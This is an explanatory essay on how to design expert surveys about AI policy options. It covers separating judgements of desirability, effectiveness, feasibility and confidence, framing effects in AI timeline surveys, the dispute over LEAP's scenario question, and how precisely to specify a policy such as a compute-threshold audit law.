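# Survey design for eliciting expert views on AI policy options and stated uncertainty

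## What does a survey measure when it asks AI experts about policy?

In an expert survey on artificial intelligence, researchers put the same questions to people who know the field, such as computer scientists, economists, lawyers or staff of AI companies, and report the distribution of their answers. Most of the large surveys have asked for probabilities and dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 when machines would outperform people at various tasks and how likely extremely bad outcomes were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 about the likelihood of several AI-related harms. Fewer surveys ask experts about policy options. A policy option is an action by a named actor, such as a law, a standard or a company practice,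 that the researchers describe and the respondents judge.

Our example throughout is a law that requires developers to pass an independent safety audit before releasing any AI model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. That amount is a rough proxy for how capable a model is likely to be. We assume the law is meant to make it less likely that a newly released model causes severe harm.

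To ask about the law, a researcher has to write an item (a single question or statement), such as "Governments should require an independent safety audit before release". The researcher also has to choose a response format, such as a rating from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a ranking, a choice between two laws, or a number. Both choices can change the results. A framing effect is a difference in the answers to logically equivalent versions of a question. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The date by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 34 years away in one format and 17 in the other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys,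 along with selection bias (the people who answer differ from those who don't) and anchoring (people's answers shift towards a number they have already seen). These problems can affect questions about policy as well as questions about dates.

### Four judgements in one question

"What do you think of this law?" is a natural thing to ask, and the answer is very hard to interpret, because a respondent has at least four things to judge:

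- Desirability: how good it would be if the law came into force.
- Effectiveness: how far the law, once in force, would achieve its stated aim.
- Feasibility: how practicable the law is, technically or politically. Could a legislature pass it, and are there enough competent auditors to carry it out?
- Confidence: how sure the respondent is of the answers to the other three.

When asked about a law requiring AI systems to be tested, four people might tick "somewhat disagree" for different reasons. An engineer thinks present-day tests would miss the dangerous behaviour. A political scientist wants the law but is certain that no parliament will pass it. A software developer expects the law to pass and to work, but also to leave the market to the few firms that can afford the auditors. The last person has barely thought about it and leans slightly against. A researcher who sees only the ticks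 will count four mild opponents. To win them over, a legislator would need better tests for the engineer, an exemption or a subsidy for the developer, and enough votes to pass the law for the political scientist.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 51 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies that aim to build AI matching or exceeding people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Agreement was lowest for the statement that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models. Because the survey recorded only levels of agreement, Schuett and colleagues could not tell whether respondents thought this was undesirable or unfeasible. The "I don't know" option was also ambiguous, since respondents could choose it because they didn't understand a proposal or because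 they understood it and were undecided. About a quarter chose it for a statement on enterprise risk management, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that many did not know what the term meant.

In the same survey, 98% of respondents agreed that labs should have outside parties audit their models. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a less favorable result. In early 2025, 24 US experts judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures, and mandatory audits came out among the least promising. The two panels were different people at different times, so the gap doesn't show that experts changed their minds. The first survey was about what companies should do, the second was about what governments should require, and only the second explicitly covered feasibility. Any of these differences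 could explain much of the gap, and these two results aren't enough to separate their effects. Someone who had heard only one of the results would have a poor idea of how experts would receive the example law.

The judgements also depend on one another. Few people would call the audit law desirable if they believed it would achieve nothing, so a desirability rating usually includes a belief about effectiveness. Feasibility is different from likelihood, because a government may be able to pass a law that it has no intention of passing. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked European experts to rate some statements both for how likely they were to come true and for how desirable they were. One statement was that the EU would establish new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels. Greater citizen participation was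 among the changes that the experts wanted but did not much expect. On a single scale, these two judgements could have cancelled out and made the experts look indifferent.

### Where experts have authority

Effectiveness is a question of fact, such as whether an audit law would reduce severe harm, even if nobody ever finds out the answer. Feasibility is also mostly factual, because it is a prediction about legislatures and the supply of auditors, but calling a law "practicable" always involves a judgment about how much trouble is too much. Confidence describes the respondent, and when questions eventually have answers, researchers can compare it with how often that respondent is right.

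Desirability depends on values as well as facts. Two experts might agree that the law would delay each release by three months and prevent one severe incident in ten, but disagree about whether the added safety justifies the delay. Knowing more about neural networks does not settle how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety, or who should bear the burden.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, found two definitions of "expert" in use. The first is a person whose judgement gets extra weight because of qualifications, experience and other signs of authority. The second is a person who makes especially accurate forecasts. Survey researchers nearly always recruit by the first definition and hope that their recruits also meet the second. According to Rae and Alexander, recruits might do so because they have information that others lack, understand the causes at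 work, or are unusually good at forecasting in general. After reviewing evidence on estimates of major accident risk, they concluded that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for local causal mechanisms that people understand well. They also want experts' estimates clearly separated from their value judgements.

Like industrial accidents, the harms that the audit law targets are rare, and there is little past data on them. By the same reasoning, experts are well qualified to answer a question like "would a two-week audit detect that this model can help someone write malicious software?" They are much less qualified to estimate how many disasters the law would prevent over ten years. A machine-learning researcher may know no more than any attentive newspaper reader about whether a legislature will pass it. Grace and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their respondents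 are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

The definition of expert elicitation includes this restriction. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan says it seeks carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity or process in the experts' own "domain of expertise", often as probabilities. The paper behind that talk, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, acknowledges that on some topics there are no experts with the knowledge to make predictions. This may well be true of parts of AI policy.

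One approach is to ask experts and the public about different things. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) weighs policy options by how much harm they would reduce, what they would cost and how the public sees them. It relies on experts for cost and on lay participation for public perception and political viability. That split seems sensible, since ordinary people will vote on the measure and live under it.

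There is still a case for asking experts what ought to happen. *Critical complexity in environmental health practice* describes a European project on environment and health that began by having experts rate their confidence in the science on subjects such as flame retardants and pesticides. Focusing only on gaps in knowledge had led to an impasse over policy, so the organisers then asked which policy actions existing knowledge could justify. The answer depends partly on how much proof a person demands before acting, and scientific expertise gives no one authority on that. But experts do know what further research is likely to find, and how soon, which matters a good deal when the alternative is to wait. For the audit law, this is a reason to ask about desirability in a separate item and to report the result as the opinion of a particular group of people.

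### Uncertainty and disagreement

Uncertainty is how unsure a respondent is of their own answer, and disagreement is how much answers differ between respondents. Either can be large while the other is small.

A panel of experts can agree that little is known about something and still disagree about what to do. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, Ravnum, Zimmer and colleagues (2012) asked specialists how confident they were in current knowledge about two flame retardants. For one of them, decaBDE, 19 of the 22 who answered rated their confidence in knowledge of how its breakdown products act in the body as "low" or "very low". This item had one of the highest agreement scores in the questionnaire. Ratings for how far the body gets rid of the chemical through urine ranged from "very high" to "very low". The experts were also split on whether existing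 knowledge was enough to justify policy action, although most thought there were already enough data to support a ban or restriction.

With numerical answers, the distinction becomes exact. Suppose each respondent describes the effect of the audit law, as a percentage reduction in severe incidents, by a probability distribution with its own mean and variance. If the researcher pools these distributions with equal weights, then

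variance of the pooled distribution = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

The average of the individual variances measures uncertainty, and the variance of the means measures disagreement. If everyone on a panel expects a 20% reduction with a standard deviation of 15 points, the individual variances average 225 and the means don't differ, so the pooled variance is 225. If half the members of another panel are certain that the reduction will be 5% and half are certain that it will be 35%, the individual variances are zero and the variance of the means is 225, so the pooled variance is again 225. A report that gave only the pooled average and spread would make the two panels look alike. Yet members of the first panel might all welcome a trial of the law, while for the second it would make more sense to find out which belief divides the two groups.

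*Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) applies this identity to a survey in which forecasters give full probability distributions for inflation. When inflation was below target, the forecasters' central expectations moved further apart, but each forecaster stayed as confident as before, so the growing disagreement was not a sign of growing doubt.

The confidence interval around a survey average shows how precisely the researchers have measured that average, and it narrows as more people answer. Grace and colleagues had a narrower interval in 2023 than in 2022, even though the predictions had not converged, and they attribute this to the larger sample.

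### Why ask about options at all?

A legislature cannot choose among policy measures from a risk estimate alone. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trajectories. Anyone who accepts that judgment has a reason to act, but still has to choose among measures such as an audit law, stricter liability, security standards or more research money. A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive doesn't settle that choice either.

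As a rough calculation, a law is worth having if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of a severe harm without the law, *r* is the fraction of that chance the law would remove, *L* is how bad the harm would be, and *C* is the total burden the law imposes. Surveys about risk collect estimates of *p* but not of *r*, and policies differ most in *r*.

The same arithmetic supports an objection to surveys about options. If *p* matters, a respondent's verdict on the law is hard to interpret without their *p*. Suppose one expert puts the chance of severe harm at 10% and thinks audits would remove a fiftieth of it, while another puts the chance at 0.4% and thinks audits would remove half. Both expect the law to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, so if they also agree on *L* and *C*, they will give the law the same rating. That rating would not show that they disagree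 about both the size of the risk and how well audits work. Convincing evidence that the danger was a tenth of what the first expert supposed would end that expert's support but not the second's.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, argue that debates about AI often treat three questions as one: how far the technology will advance, what that would do to the economy, and what governments should do about it. The best policy depends on the answers to the first two, which remain unsettled. They therefore put all three questions to the same respondents. They asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then for the marginal effect of six policies (the difference each would make compared with its absence), and separately for whether the respondent supported each one. The experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because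 they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they held different beliefs about how fast it would arrive. A survey that asked only about timelines and policy would have missed the main source of this disagreement.

I think the objection is right as far as it goes, though it bites harder on some answers than on others.

Respondents who believe that auditors cannot detect dangerous capabilities will reject the audit law whether the chance of severe harm is 1% or 20%. Those who believe that audits work but are expensive may well oppose it at 1% and support it at 20%. A researcher can tell the two groups apart by asking whether they would support the law at each probability.

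## How well do questions about probabilities and dates work?

Asking experts whether they would support the audit law at a 1% or a 20% chance of severe harm is more useful if they can also say which figure is closer to the truth. For a decade, researchers have asked AI experts for numerical estimates, mostly of dates.

### Two ways to ask when

Grace and colleagues used the two standard formats in 2023. In the fixed-years framing, the researcher asks how likely AI is to reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the researcher asks how many years it will be until the chance of reaching the milestone is 10%, 50% and 90%.

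Both framings elicit points on the same curve. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability, in one respondent's opinion, that AI reaches the milestone within *t* years. In the first framing, the respondent gives *F*(10), *F*(20) and *F*(50), and in the second, the values of *t* at which *F*(*t*) is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Someone who sees an even chance within 20 years should answer "50%" to one question and "20 years" to the other. The framings are therefore logically equivalent, although with only three questions each they usually give different points on the curve.

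The best evidence on whether people treat them as equivalent comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. To compare the two groups, the researchers first have to fill in the rest of each person's curve. They fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive times with two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. Its density is

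*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which here makes the total probability equal 1. For each respondent they choose the *k* and *θ* that bring the cumulative curve closest to the three stated points, by least squares. Then they average everyone's curves and read off the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps, the fitting and the averaging, involve judgement. One consequence is easy to miss: a gamma curve always gets to 100% in the end, so the method has no room for a respondent who thinks the milestone may never come.

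*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which covers the first wave, reports framing effects in every prediction question and in the pilot studies. In the 2023 wave, the two framings produced the answers of 17 and 34 years described above, with the fixed-years group giving the later date, as in earlier waves. The researchers assigned the framings at random, so differences between the groups of respondents don't explain the gap. It was also larger than the 11-year gap in the same survey between respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and everyone else. Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate and give the two equal weight, so their much-quoted 2047 combines answers of about 2040 from one group and about 2057 from the other.

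### Tasks and occupations

A change of wording in the same survey made a bigger difference. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what businesses would adopt.

| Wave | Respondents | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations | Gap |
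|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In all three waves, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was later than the date for every task. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, this is inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain it. They note that only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when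 they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or predicted adoption despite the instructions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 69-year gap but wrongly defines the earlier milestone as machines that can carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey by other researchers and is much easier to meet. With it, the gap no longer seems puzzling, because it looks like a sensible difference between "most jobs" and "all jobs".

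AI Impacts has since run a fourth wave, in 2024, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

### When "never" is a possible answer

Framing does not always make a detectable difference. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Researchers asked for the probability by fixed years gave medians of 1% for the time of the survey, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Those asked for the year matching fixed probabilities gave medians of 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%.

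The raw answers differ in the usual direction, with 70% by 2100 in one framing and 90% in the other. But when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the framings (*p* = 0.88). This counts against assuming that asking about fixed years will double the predicted time whatever the subject, though it doesn't prove that the framings are interchangeable.

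Their survey also shows where the logical equivalence fails. The AI researchers gave a mean probability of 29% that AI systems will *never* have subjective experience. For a person who believes exactly that, *F*(*t*) levels off at 71% and never reaches 90%. That person can answer the fixed-years question honestly, but can't name a year when the fixed-probabilities question asks for the 90% point. Dreksler and colleagues think the lack of a "never" option may have made the forecasts too early. The same problem would arise with "when will a major legislature pass an audit law?", since many respondents will think that it may never happen.

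### The dispute over the expert panel's scenarios

Some outcomes have no agreed measure, which makes it hard to say what a probability estimate refers to. This caused an argument in late 2025 over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events).

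One of its questions described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report and its announcement *Introducing LEAP* presented this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

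Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, made two complaints. The first was about the answer options. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected much less could only choose "slow", and the descriptions might have raised everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that the wording "best matching" let "slow" cover any slower progress, that more scenarios would have burdened respondents, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

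Another defender argued that respondents had given the slow scenario only 28%, so they could hardly have found it wildly ambitious. Bouchard answered that if the figure had been 95%, someone could have cited that as proof that the framing hadn't misled respondents. Bouchard is right. To find out whether wording matters, a survey needs to give a second version to a random half of the sample, as the Expert Survey does.

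The second complaint was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote might go with a 90% chance of winning. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability *q*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't. The share that the panelist should expect on average is

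*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

The average is 24% for a panelist with *q* = 20%, *a* = 80% and *b* = 10%, and also for one with *q* = 10%, *a* = 60% and *b* = 20%. The second panelist thinks rapid progress is half as likely as the first does, but has less faith in the panel's ability to recognise it. It is also not obvious that people would work out an average at all. The first panelist might just report the most likely result, which is 10%.

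At least one panelist misread the question. A forecaster who had been citing the figure in an online argument admitted taking it as the chance that a scenario would get the most votes, and largely withdrew the argument. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the announcement, which now give 23% as the share of panelists expected to pick the rapid scenario.

The wording was roundabout because nobody can measure "the general level of AI progress". People may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a plain probability could never be marked right or wrong, but the panel's own vote can be counted. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution. A group's judgement stands in for a fact that nobody can observe directly, and researchers can reward people for predicting that judgement well. The audit law would raise the same difficulty, because whether it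 had prevented severe incidents would depend on what would have happened without it. A researcher could instead ask what experts will conclude in 2032.

A prediction of that kind is useful as long as it doesn't replace the respondent's own opinion. It would be safer to ask respondents first for the probability that the law will reduce severe incidents, and then for the probability that more than half of the panel will say in 2032 that it did. The second answer can be scored.

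### What numbers are good for

Despite all these faults, numerical answers have advantages over ratings such as "somewhat agree", the most important being that people can check them. One common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that then happened scores 0.01, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. A lower average score over many questions indicates a better forecaster.

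Numerical answers also let researchers track opinion over time. The Expert Survey asked the same 32 questions about particular tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average. The expected date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. A framing that biases every wave in the same way distorts a trend less than it distorts any single date. Of the two framings used in 2023, even the one that produced the later date gave 34 years, which was below the combined 2022 figure of 37.

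Numerical answers can also be used directly in a calculation of costs and benefits, but any errors in them will affect the result. Suppose the harms that the audit law is meant to prevent become possible only when machines can do every task, and that the chance of this happening is the same each year. If one framing of the question yields a 50% chance within 17 years, the chance within ten years is about 33%. If another framing yields a 50% chance within 34 years, the ten-year chance is about 18%. The change in framing alone reduces the largest burden that the law could justify over that decade by nearly half.

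Questions about very small probabilities work worse. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. These medians differ by a factor of 750,000, which is too much for a cost-benefit analysis that relies on them to be useful. The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard regarded this as a problem with measuring low probabilities rather than with wording in general. That seems fair, but the probabilities of severe harm that matter for AI policy are often low.

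### How the forecasts have turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with events as of October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. That happened in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be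 $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In the 2023 wave of the Expert Survey, researchers put the 50% date for solving long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. In the 2024 wave, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, as Todd notes, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. An early arrival is consistent with a 50% date, since half of the probability lies before it, but few respondents can have put much of that probability on the first two years. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

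Some forecasts were accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a separate set of forecasts for the end of 2025, and the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 points too low.

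Todd's review is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include. The misses also aren't independent, because if AI progress speeds up, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. He attributes many of his own errors to one uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. The record is therefore weaker evidence of a permanent bias than you would expect from the number of misses, and shifting every expert date earlier by a fixed amount would be a mistake. The record does show that a panel's central date can be wrong by decades, and that superforecasters' good record in geopolitics did not carry over to AI.

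The danger for policy advice is that officials treat such a date as a deadline. In 2024, an official who read that AI was about thirty years from solving famous open problems could have concluded that rules for systems of that ability could wait. An official who had foreseen the benchmark scores perfectly and inferred mass unemployment by 2026 would also have been wrong. Advice about a law also depends on politics, the economy and culture. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that well-known AI forecasters have a much better record on technical progress than on these subjects, and that these subjects now matter more to how AI turns out.

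A government can depend less on the date by tying a rule to something it can observe. The audit law, for example, applies to any model whose training passes the set amount of computation, whether that happens next year or in 2040. An expert can judge such a law without knowing the year, but needs to know the amount.

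## How specific must a policy option be?

If a questionnaire asks about an audit law without stating the amount of computation at which it applies, respondents will assume their own. One expert may picture a threshold that only the five largest developers reach, and another a threshold that university laboratories also reach. If the first supports the law and the second opposes it, the researcher records a disagreement, even if both would give the same answer about either version. The researcher can also record agreement when people who want incompatible laws tick the same box.

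For two experts to judge the same option, they need the same understanding of who acts, whom the rule binds, what those people must do, and above what threshold. They also need the same understanding of who enforces the rule, what it costs, who pays, when it starts, and what would happen without it.

### From a slogan to a law

Someone could agree that "governments should regulate advanced AI" while thinking of either labels on chatbots or a worldwide ban on training large models. Five changes turn this vague statement into the audit law.

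1. "The US Congress should regulate companies that develop AI models." Respondents can no longer think of a United Nations agency, or of their own government, which they may trust more than Congress. They also can't assume that the rules bind the hospitals and banks that use AI.
2. "The US Congress should require companies that develop AI models to pass an independent safety audit before releasing a model." This excludes subsidies, transparency reports and lawsuits after an accident. The word "pass" excludes an audit that a developer can fail before releasing the model anyway.
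3. "... before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations." Nobody can now take the law to cover student projects. The exact number matters. As Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models with systemic risks, while a US executive order used 10²⁶, ten times as much.
4. "A federal agency would accredit the auditors and could fine violators up to 3% of annual revenue. Developers would pay for the audits, and auditors would have three months to complete each one." Without these sentences, a sceptic may expect developers to hire friendly auditors and ignore the law when it suits them. Others may expect taxpayers to pay, or releases to wait for years.
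5. "The law would take effect on 1 January 2028. Without it, no federal law would require such audits." The date deals with the worry that the law would start before there were any auditors. The last sentence fixes the comparison. A person who wants a complete halt to AI development might otherwise reject the audit law for being weaker than a halt, and look like an opponent of regulation.

The result has 77 words, compared with five in the slogan, but it still doesn't specify what counts as passing, whether a developer may use an unaudited model internally, or whether a small change to an audited model requires a new audit. A researcher could keep adding clauses, but can reasonably stop when, for each remaining gap, respondents would all assume the same thing or would give the same answer whatever they assumed.

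The text also rightly omits the price of an audit. A legislator can write fines and deadlines into a law, but any price in the text would be the researcher's prediction, and some respondents will know more about the price than the researcher does.

### Gaps that respondents fill in

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a treaty loosely in one question of its survey *AI and the Next Global Order* and tightly in another. Experts first rate how much certain events would change their expectations for 2035, including the adoption of "a binding international AI treaty or governance framework". Later they judge how likely it is that, by 2035, a treaty will be in force with legally binding obligations and verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting". The later question compares this with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors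 check what states do with nuclear material.

A treaty whose members only sent in voluntary reports might satisfy the first wording but not the second. The second wording still doesn't specify who has to sign. Thirty countries could meet it without the United States or China, and a respondent who assumes both must join will think the treaty much less likely. The next question, about who would have driven such an agreement, returns to the phrase "binding multilateral AI governance framework", and respondents can't tell whether this still includes verification.

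Researchers sometimes leave a policy option vague on purpose. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts mentioned earlier, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked how severe AI risks would be in two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because a more specific version, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored respondents on a number when even experts wouldn't know what it meant in practice. They accept that experts may have imagined different packages of policies, which adds noise to the comparison.

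The point about GDP is fair, but the survey could have named some measures, such as audits, liability and security standards, without giving any number. "Noise" may also understate the problem. Noise tends to cancel out in an average, but if most of the experts imagined stronger policies than governments would adopt, the average is too optimistic. Calling the efforts "cost-effective" also assumes part of the answer, since efforts that do nothing about a risk are not a cost-effective way to reduce it.

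Ordinary words can make a statement ambiguous even when a survey defines its technical terms. In the thresholds survey, Schuett and colleagues gave 166 experts a set of definitions and then 98 statements about thresholds, the points above which an AI system needs extra precautions. Two of the five statements with the highest agreement turned out to be ambiguous because of words the researchers had not defined. "Thresholds should be future-proof" could mean that they should withstand technological change or, as the researchers intended, that someone should update them often. Some respondents may have read "thresholds should be enforceable" as a remark about what kind of threshold to choose, and others as a call for new legal powers.

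### Two proposals in one statement

Even a detailed item can be impossible to answer if it is double-barrelled, meaning that it asks for a single answer to two questions. In the second round of their 2024 survey, Ojanen and colleagues asked whether the EU should primarily update existing legislation from sectors such as health and transport "instead of introducing new, AI-specific legislation". Their example of new legislation was the AI Liability Directive. A respondent who wants both, as some apparently did, has no good answer. The panel leaned towards agreement, averaging 3.58 out of 5, but in the comments some respondents still treated the directive or something like it as an important addition.

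Another item was that the EU should regulate computing power and chips "instead of merely focusing on" the uses of AI. The word "merely" means that a person who wants both can easily agree. The same attitude, that the EU should do two things at once, therefore leads to agreement with this statement and hesitation over the other.

Answers are also hard to interpret when an item combines a policy with its instruments. In the same round, 80% of the experts disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standardisation, conformity assessments and codes of practice. Yet 55% rated a standardisation process with industry as somewhat or very important for keeping EU rules flexible. These percentages are rough because there were fewer than 20 respondents, but the most likely explanation is that the experts objected to leaving industry in charge, not to standards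 themselves. An official who saw only the first result could easily take it as a rejection of technical standards.

The usual solution is to split the item. Respondents can separately rate updating the old laws and writing new ones, then choose which should come first. Splitting is wrong, though, when the parts only make sense together. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports that 74% of Americans favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons *and* creating an international agency to enforce the ban. Some people may like the ban but distrust the agency. If the treaty includes both, they have to weigh one against the other, as a government would. For the audit law, it makes little sense to ask about the audit without the fine.

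### What detail costs

Every added clause gives respondents another reason to say no. Suppose everyone on a panel likes the idea of an audit law, but each of eight details puts off a random tenth of the members. Only 0.9⁸, or 43%, would accept the whole text. In practice people put up with details they dislike, and the same people tend to object to several, so the loss would probably be smaller. But a "no" still doesn't show whether a respondent opposes all regulation or would just have preferred a 2029 start.

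One remedy is to offer a finer set of answers: "yes, as written", "yes, with at most minor alterations", "only with major changes" and "no". However, "minor" is vague. Moving the start date by a year probably qualifies, but some respondents might also count raising the threshold tenfold, which could exempt most developers. Researchers should therefore ask anyone who picks a middle answer which clause they would change, and report support for the policy "as written" separately from support "with alterations".

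A second remedy is to vary one detail at random between respondents, as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI does with its framings. Half might see a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the other half 10²⁶. Small samples limit this method. With 166 experts in two equal groups and support near 50%, the margin of error on the difference in support is about 15 percentage points, so an expert survey can test one or two details at most and will miss small effects.

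Surveys of the public can describe policy options less specifically. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents pairs of proposals that vary in three details: whether the purpose is safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms develop the rules, and whether the rules are national or international. Respondents aren't told what the rules would require, so their answers can show who they want to write the rules but not which rules they want.

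Researchers can also catch misreadings before the survey goes out by having a few people from the target group think aloud as they answer it. This finds problems that discussing the questions may miss. Ojanen and colleagues tested their questions at an expert roundtable in Brussels, which approved of the general scope and direction. They still had to discard a first-round item that asked respondents to rate the importance of five goals from 1 to 5, because some ranked the goals instead, using each number once. Two questions earlier, respondents had ranked five other things from 1 to 5, which probably explains the mistake. Even one tester thinking aloud might well have exposed the problem.

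Some of the detail can go outside the item. CISSM gives respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from each side have reviewed. A similar public survey from February 2024, described in Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed mandatory testing of new AI programs that make important decisions. Respondents first read that a government can either wait until a product has harmed someone or step in beforehand, as it does with new drugs. This explains the alternative in a few lines. The comparison with drugs conveys a lot, but it also brings in people's feelings about drug regulators.

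Precise options also become outdated quickly. The US government has rescinded the order that used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so an item that described it as current law would now be wrong. In a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey, 14 of 45 participants warned that limits on computation soon become outdated, partly because developers learn to do more with less computation. CFR avoids this problem by defining "frontier" AI as the leading edge at whatever time a question is about. That definition will still apply in 2035, but nobody can tell today which models it will cover then.

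Describing options in detail also makes a survey longer. At 77 words each, 98 options would come to about 7,500 words, or half an hour of reading, before any time spent on answers. Even with 98 short statements, the number of answers per statement in the thresholds survey fell from about 160 at the beginning to about 113 at the end. A survey can cover many options loosely or a few precisely. One sentence per option is enough for a ministry that wants to know which of thirty directions to explore, but a committee considering a bill needs the survey to include the full text. A survey in rounds can start with brief descriptions of many options and then give the full version of the few that matter most.

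### Drawing up the list

A survey can only measure support for the options on its list. Researchers usually collect these from existing laws, bills, company policies and academic papers. Options that opponents of regulation would propose are also worth adding, as is leaving the law as it is.

None of the 98 statements in the thresholds survey addressed whether thresholds are a suitable tool. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and that asking about computation and capabilities may have suggested that thresholds should concern a model's properties. They had asked outside researchers to check the statements for bias. But two of their partners had drafted policy papers on thresholds, and people who work on a tool are not the most likely to notice such an omission. Some participants did question whether thresholds are suitable.

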